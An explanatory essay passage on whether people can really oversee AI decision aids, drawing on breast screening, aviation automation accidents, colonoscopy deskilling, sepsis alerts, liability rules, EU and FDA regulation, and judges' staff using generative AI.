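A system can also sort cases before anyone looks at them. In the Swedish breast screening trial, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Sorting makes sense because people use advice worst on hard cases. In two of Zhang's experiments, where participants guessed people's professions from short biographies or recognised images, they relied on the AI less appropriately as the decisions became harder. Explanations reduced over-reliance in the biography experiment, but only on the easier decisions.

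Cresswell and colleagues found that unaided people did worst on the examples that were also hard for the system, which were the ones that got long lists. A hospital that hands its system's hardest cases to one doctor may therefore be giving her the cases she is most likely to get wrong. Adding a second reader, as the Swedish clinics did, is safer. The remaining danger is that when the software wrongly rates a scan with cancer as easy, only one reader checks it.

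### What a second check adds

Suppose a system and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers. If they miss them independently and the clinic follows up whenever either finds something, it misses only the cancers that both miss:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose the radiologist sees the system's result first and, for half of the cancers it misses, accepts the result without looking properly. She reads the other half as carefully as before and misses 10% of them. The pair now misses

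0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055, or 5.5%

The second check was supposed to cut missed cancers to a tenth, and it has not even halved them.

If the radiologist reads the scan first, she can't make this mistake, but she may reject the system's correction when it is right. She misses 10% of cancers, and the system finds nine-tenths of those. If she accepts its correction only half the time, the pair catches another 4.5% of all cancers and again misses 5.5%. Clinics that make doctors commit to an answer first therefore also need doctors who are willing to change it.

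Even perfect discipline doesn't guarantee independent errors, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. Suppose all the misses come from the hardest 20% of cancers, and the system and the radiologist each miss half of those. Each misses 10% of cancers overall, but the pair misses 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%, although neither has influenced the other. If the radiologist accepts half of the system's misses without checking them, the pair misses 7.5%.

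A second check also adds false alarms. If each of them wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, independently, the clinic will call back 19%.

The AI's answer can also fail to be independent. In the trial with 70 doctors, the AI was supposed to analyse each case separately before comparing its view with the doctor's. Its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of the examined cases when the AI answered first, but in 48% when the doctor did. The doctor's answer was already in the conversation and had apparently influenced the model's. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is therefore relying partly on her own opinion. The remedy is to send the model the case without her answer and show the two answers together only when both are complete.

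### Evidence from people at work

Sorting has the strongest support, because the Swedish trial took place in working clinics. Researchers tested withheld answers and the order of advice on clinicians, and in-flight hints on pilots, but they used written cases, images or a simulator. In the experiments described here, the evidence that conformal lists, hedged wording and enforced waiting improve decisions comes from members of the public. None of the participants were judges. A judge, who has to defend her decision in public, may react differently to a hedge or a list than someone paid a small fee to label photographs.

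### When advice should start an argument

All these measures aim to make people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think this aim suits only problems where everyone knows the options and what counts as success. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He relied on correct advice, but he never asked whether he needed the shortest path, or whether to wait or turn back.

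In cases like this, Benk and Sokol want people and AI to work out together which goals and options matter, and to dispute them if necessary. This approach suits a bail hearing, where a judge who only asks whether to believe the risk score may never consider that a reminder or a lift to court would solve the problem. It is poorly suited to a collision warning, because the goal is obvious and there is no time to argue.

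Benk and Sokol concede that it is hard to judge decisions by how people reached them, since few would call the injured hiker's choice a success. A system that argues with its user may also raise bad objections, and the user still has to judge them. The AI in the doctors' trial criticised their diagnoses and invited them to discuss the case. On average, this helped the doctors who had answered first. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the exchange, but in 8% the doctor replaced a better answer with a worse one.

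## Who oversees the system and answers for the decision

A doctor can question an AI system's advice only if she knows the system is acting, has time to look at the case, and has enough skill to judge it. She also needs the authority to overrule the system and some confidence that nobody will punish her for it. Hospitals, airlines and courts often call a person in her position the "human in the loop" and count her as a safeguard. If any of these conditions is missing, she can't serve as one, though she may still take the blame when something goes wrong.

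### Pilots who did not know about the system

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the new model's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. When the nose seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring it down. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

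Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It reasoned that pilots didn't need to know the cause, because a false activation would look like a fault they had already trained for, in which the tail's motor keeps running by itself and the crew switches it off. This reasoning had some merit. The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, suggested switching off the motor, and they landed safely even though none of them had heard of MCAS.

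The next crew had no third pilot. Their control column was shaking and they had warnings about speed and height, which pointed to other faults. The tail moved in bursts rather than continuously. The captain countered the movement more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer, who soon lost control. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had also assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

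Boeing had told airlines what to do by the time of the second accident, and the Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. They knew about the system and had the right to overrule it, but they no longer had the physical means to do so.

### A crew out of practice

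Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at night in June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure an aircraft's speed. Without reliable speed readings the autopilot disconnected, and a co-pilot took over. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings came back within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

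The French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. The aircraft's stall warning made things worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

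The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mostly about factories and power plants. Designers automate whatever they can, she argued, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching, because even a motivated person can't look closely for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would often arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, while the Air France co-pilot had seconds.

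The person also takes over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than everyday operation. Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants could do it because they had once run them by hand, experience their successors would not have. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

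This is an argument for practice, not against autopilots, since flying became much safer over the same decades in which cockpits became more automatic. American regulators have since made airlines train their crews to recover from a full stall. Another problem Bainbridge raised is harder to fix by training. If a computer decides better than a person because it weighs more factors more quickly, the person can't check its reasoning as it works. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, much like a radiologist looking at a computer's mark on a scan.

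### Colonoscopy without the software

Doctors who use AI every day might lose skills as pilots do. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provided the first evidence from patients. It studied doctors at four clinics in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics began to use software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

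They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and put it down partly to over-reliance on the software.

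The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed over those months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed in age and sex. After the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period, but other differences may remain. Zhou also notes that they didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when doctors do most of their looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or the mix of patients could explain a change over such short periods, and it found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming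 AI alone. The doctors may also have hurried, because the number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with the software.

Three months also seems too short for a doctor with 28 years of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. A change of habit is more likely. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor used to the software pointing things out may search less when it is off. The numbers of cancers and advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, so doctors probably missed the less dangerous growths, though these figures are small.

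If the finding is right, a clinic may still be better off with the software. In pooled trials, its benefit was 8.1 percentage points. If doctors lose 6 points whenever it is off, the clinic gains overall as long as it is off for less than 8.1/(8.1 + 6.0), or 57%, of examinations. But in some of those trials the same doctors did examinations both with and without the software, and the Polish researchers raised the possibility that these doctors were already performing below their old standard without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining each trial's design. If it were true of all the trials, the real benefit would be only 2.1 points, and the software would do net harm once it was off for more than about 26% of examinations. Her hospital tried such software for three months, found no significant benefit, and stopped using it.

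### Authority and the fear of punishment

An overseer can have the knowledge, time and skill to recognise wrong advice and still follow it. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software flagged a patient for sepsis. She believed the alert was false because his leukaemia could explain the blood count that had probably triggered it. Hospital rules required her to draw blood unless a doctor agreed that she could override the alert, and she said she would face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the blood, which exposed a vulnerable patient to a small risk of infection.

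The nurse acted sensibly under those rules, because she may lose her job if she overrides a true alert, whereas nobody will question her if she obeys a false one and the patient suffers a little. A nurse in that position will obey almost every alert, even on a ward where eleven in twelve are false. Managers could spot this in their own records. If most alerts prove false and staff almost never override them, nobody is overseeing the system in practice.

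A lack of time can remove the choice just as thoroughly. A nurse who gets 30 alerts in a shift would need two and a half hours to check them at five minutes each. If the hospital has not set aside that time, it has decided that she will not check most of the alerts.

Hospitals do need some limit on overriding alerts, since staff also reject correct ones. Asking for a short written reason seems fairer than threatening discipline, provided somebody reads the reasons. The hospital would learn where its software fails from seeing similar reasons repeated, such as "leukaemia patient".

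### The person who signs and the company that built it

The professional who signs a decision often can't check the advice behind it. The company that made the system can check it far better, but can argue that the system only gave advice and the professional decided. American courts have long accepted a version of this argument for drugs and many medical devices. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor.

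There is a good case for holding the professional responsible. A patient or defendant then has a particular person to question, and someone who may have to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it. But the threat of blame makes people more careful only about things they can control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator in such systems a "moral crumple zone" (2019), because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Flight 447, where public attention went more to the pilots' mistakes than to how the automation had left them unprepared.

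Doctors' organisations are now making the opposite case. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices built on generative AI. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. Doctors have an obvious interest in making the companies responsible, but the argument is sound for any fault that is the same at every hospital. Epic's newer sepsis model runs in 731 hospitals, so if it fails on transplant patients, one good test by Epic could find the fault without each hospital having to test for it separately.

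However, a maker can't fully control how its system is used. The hospital chooses the threshold for alerts and may use the software on patients it was never designed for, and a doctor can ask a language model anything. Makers would also charge for the extra risk or withdraw some products. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber speaks for the companies that would bear the cost, but patients would also lose out if useful tools never reached them.

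Some people who accept Andreas Matthias's argument that nobody is to blame in such cases would rather compensate victims from a common fund, so that patients don't have to prove anyone's fault. But a fund gives nobody a reason to do better unless each company's contribution rises with the harm its products do. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent this gap in responsibility. They hold that people have meaningful control over a system only if someone involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. A hospital could apply this test before it switches a system on, and treat the system as not ready if nobody on the staff or at the maker fits the description.

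Dividing responsibility according to who could have found the fault seems fairest. The maker would answer for failures that its own testing should have revealed, and the hospital for using the system on the wrong patients, failing to monitor it or giving staff no time. The doctor would answer for what only she could see, such as a patient who was plainly getting worse while the system gave no warning. Each of them may blame the other two. Courts have long handled this problem by letting the victim recover full damages from any one of the parties at fault and leaving those parties to split the cost among themselves.

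Getting money from a company is easier than holding individuals responsible. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived regulators about MCAS. American prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Europe's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives both makers and users of AI duties that apply before any harm occurs. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps a judge research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case, but not software for office tasks such as removing names from judgments. Much medical software also counts as high-risk because it already needs an outside safety check. The Act bans some practices altogether. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the prediction of individual crimes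 among them, though the ban covers predictions based only on a person's profile or personality.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records, have the system log its own operation, and tell users how accurate it is. They must also design it so that people can oversee it. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

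These duties cover most of what a real overseer needs, including knowledge, skill and authority. They do not mention time, though one could read it into "support", and they do not specifically protect a nurse from discipline for overriding an alert.

Most of them are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets new dates:

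| System | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including courts | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need a safety check, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The stated reason is that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities who would enforce the rules. That is fair, since a company can't show that it meets a standard nobody has written. But the regulation also has a generous exemption for older systems. If a maker has lawfully sold a single unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could buy an older model of scan reader in 2029 that has never had to meet those duties, though the existing law on medical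 devices would still apply. This discourages makers from updating old designs, which is the wrong incentive for software that gets worse as patients and practice change.

The same regulation weakened a duty that affects the overseer's skill. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

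According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay does not affect the Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models or most of the duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Aviation follows a separate route, in which the EU writes the Act's requirements into aviation law, and EASA's proposed rules are part of that work.

A separate European law, the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It treats software as a product and is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026. If a case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, a court may presume one. This helps when a model is secret or unreadable, because the maker then has to show that its system was sound.

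### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. FDA checks medical devices, but in 2016 Congress took some clinical software out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the latest guidance on the exemption, dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued only three weeks earlier. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

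1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

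A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition, and one that advises patients directly fails the third. Under the fourth, FDA doesn't exempt software meant for urgent decisions, because it reasons that people over-rely on automatic advice more when they are in a hurry. For example, FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but a tool that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alert would seem to be a device too.

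The new guidance is looser than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*, the earlier version ruled out software that produced a risk score, and the new one drops that language. Software may also now give a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The maker will usually be the first to judge whether that is so, and a doctor who sees a single recommendation is no longer prompted to consider others. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* adds that FDA has eased what a maker must disclose and now recommends a summary of the method that is detailed enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the advice.

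FDA also recommends that makers describe in plain language the data they used and the results of their tests, and that the software point out missing or unexpected facts about the patient. This is more information than most doctors get. But the exemption depends on whether the software is *intended* to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, and the experiment with marked X-rays suggests that busy doctors may not do so. The exemption replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's, so if the doctor doesn't check, nobody does. EASA would similarly waive approval for a tool whose output people fully verify.

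The FDA has not yet settled how to treat devices built on generative AI. In 2026 it published a discussion paper that sorts them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber of Commerce supports that approach in principle. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. Using both scales makes sense, because an AI agent that orders drugs needs closer control than one that suggests them, even if both make the same mistakes.

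### Judges and generative AI

In July 2025 the central administration of the US federal courts sent interim suggestions on using AI to all federal judges and their staff. A letter to the Senate summarises them (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2025). The advice cautions against handing core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that judges and staff independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and reminds them that they remain accountable for work done with its help. It also suggests that judges consider whether to disclose that they used AI.

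In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-generated errors. Bloomberg Law reports that an intern for Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting order quoted passages that do not appear in the cases it cited. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Henry Wingate had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an opinion. According to FedScoop, the errors in the two orders included misquotations and references to people who had nothing to do with the case. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges told the Senate the rulings had not gone through their chambers' usual review.

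Everyone involved had the skill to find these mistakes. But the judges who signed had not used the AI themselves, and they had no reason to be suspicious of a document that looked like any other draft. A judge can't oversee a tool she doesn't know her staff are using. The first 737 MAX crews were also unaware of a system they were supposed to oversee, but unlike them, a judge can find out by asking her staff.

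ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the litigants found the errors. Courts have an advantage in catching errors because rulings are public and each side's lawyers have a strong motive to read them closely, whereas no opposing party reads a patient's notes. This protection is weaker for defendants without lawyers, who are unlikely to look up the cases a ruling cites.

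Checking everything is reasonable advice for citations, but much less realistic for a summary of 2,000 pages of evidence, because a full check means reading all 2,000 pages. For such work, a judge would do better to decide beforehand which tasks to give the tool, as the interim guidance also encourages courts to do. Evidence from machines raises a similar problem. The courts' rules committee has proposed a new Rule 707 to govern machine-learning output used as opinion evidence when no expert testifies about it. Eric Loomis could not examine the weights behind his risk score, but the proposed rule would at least give a party a basis for challenging the machine's reliability.

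### Whether law makes systems trustworthy

One could object that all this law only settles who pays. A clear liability rule doesn't help a patient who dies because a system missed her infection. Official approval doesn't guarantee safety either. Regulators approved the 737 MAX after leaving much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees.

Liability for mistakes makes companies and hospitals take more care only if victims can trace the harm. Suppose a missed infection does €1 million of harm, and only one victim in 20 learns that the software was at fault. The maker then expects to pay €50,000 per case and will spend too little on prevention. Missed cases are the hardest errors to notice and the ones where over-reliance does the most damage, so liability alone will work worst for them.

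Good law also makes people produce evidence. If a system keeps logs, its users report failures, and somebody independent investigates, faults come to light that no single victim could have found. Aviation does this best. Under international rules, accident investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts, which makes it easier for people to tell them the truth. After the second 737 MAX accident, regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months or more. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compared readings from both sensors and acted only once each time the nose rose too high, and American regulators required pilots to train for it in a simulator. Few hospitals or courts have anything comparable for errors made with AI.

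Law can also supply part of what trust seems to require. On Hawley's account, people trust someone to keep a commitment, and a legal duty gives a software maker or a hospital a commitment that others can enforce, even if the software can't have one. The duty gives a patient grounds to expect that someone will look for the software's faults and fix them, though it doesn't make the software more accurate. In Europe, many of these duties have been written into law but don't yet apply. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a defendant who wants to know whether anyone competent oversees the software that helped his judge will depend mostly on the court's own rules.
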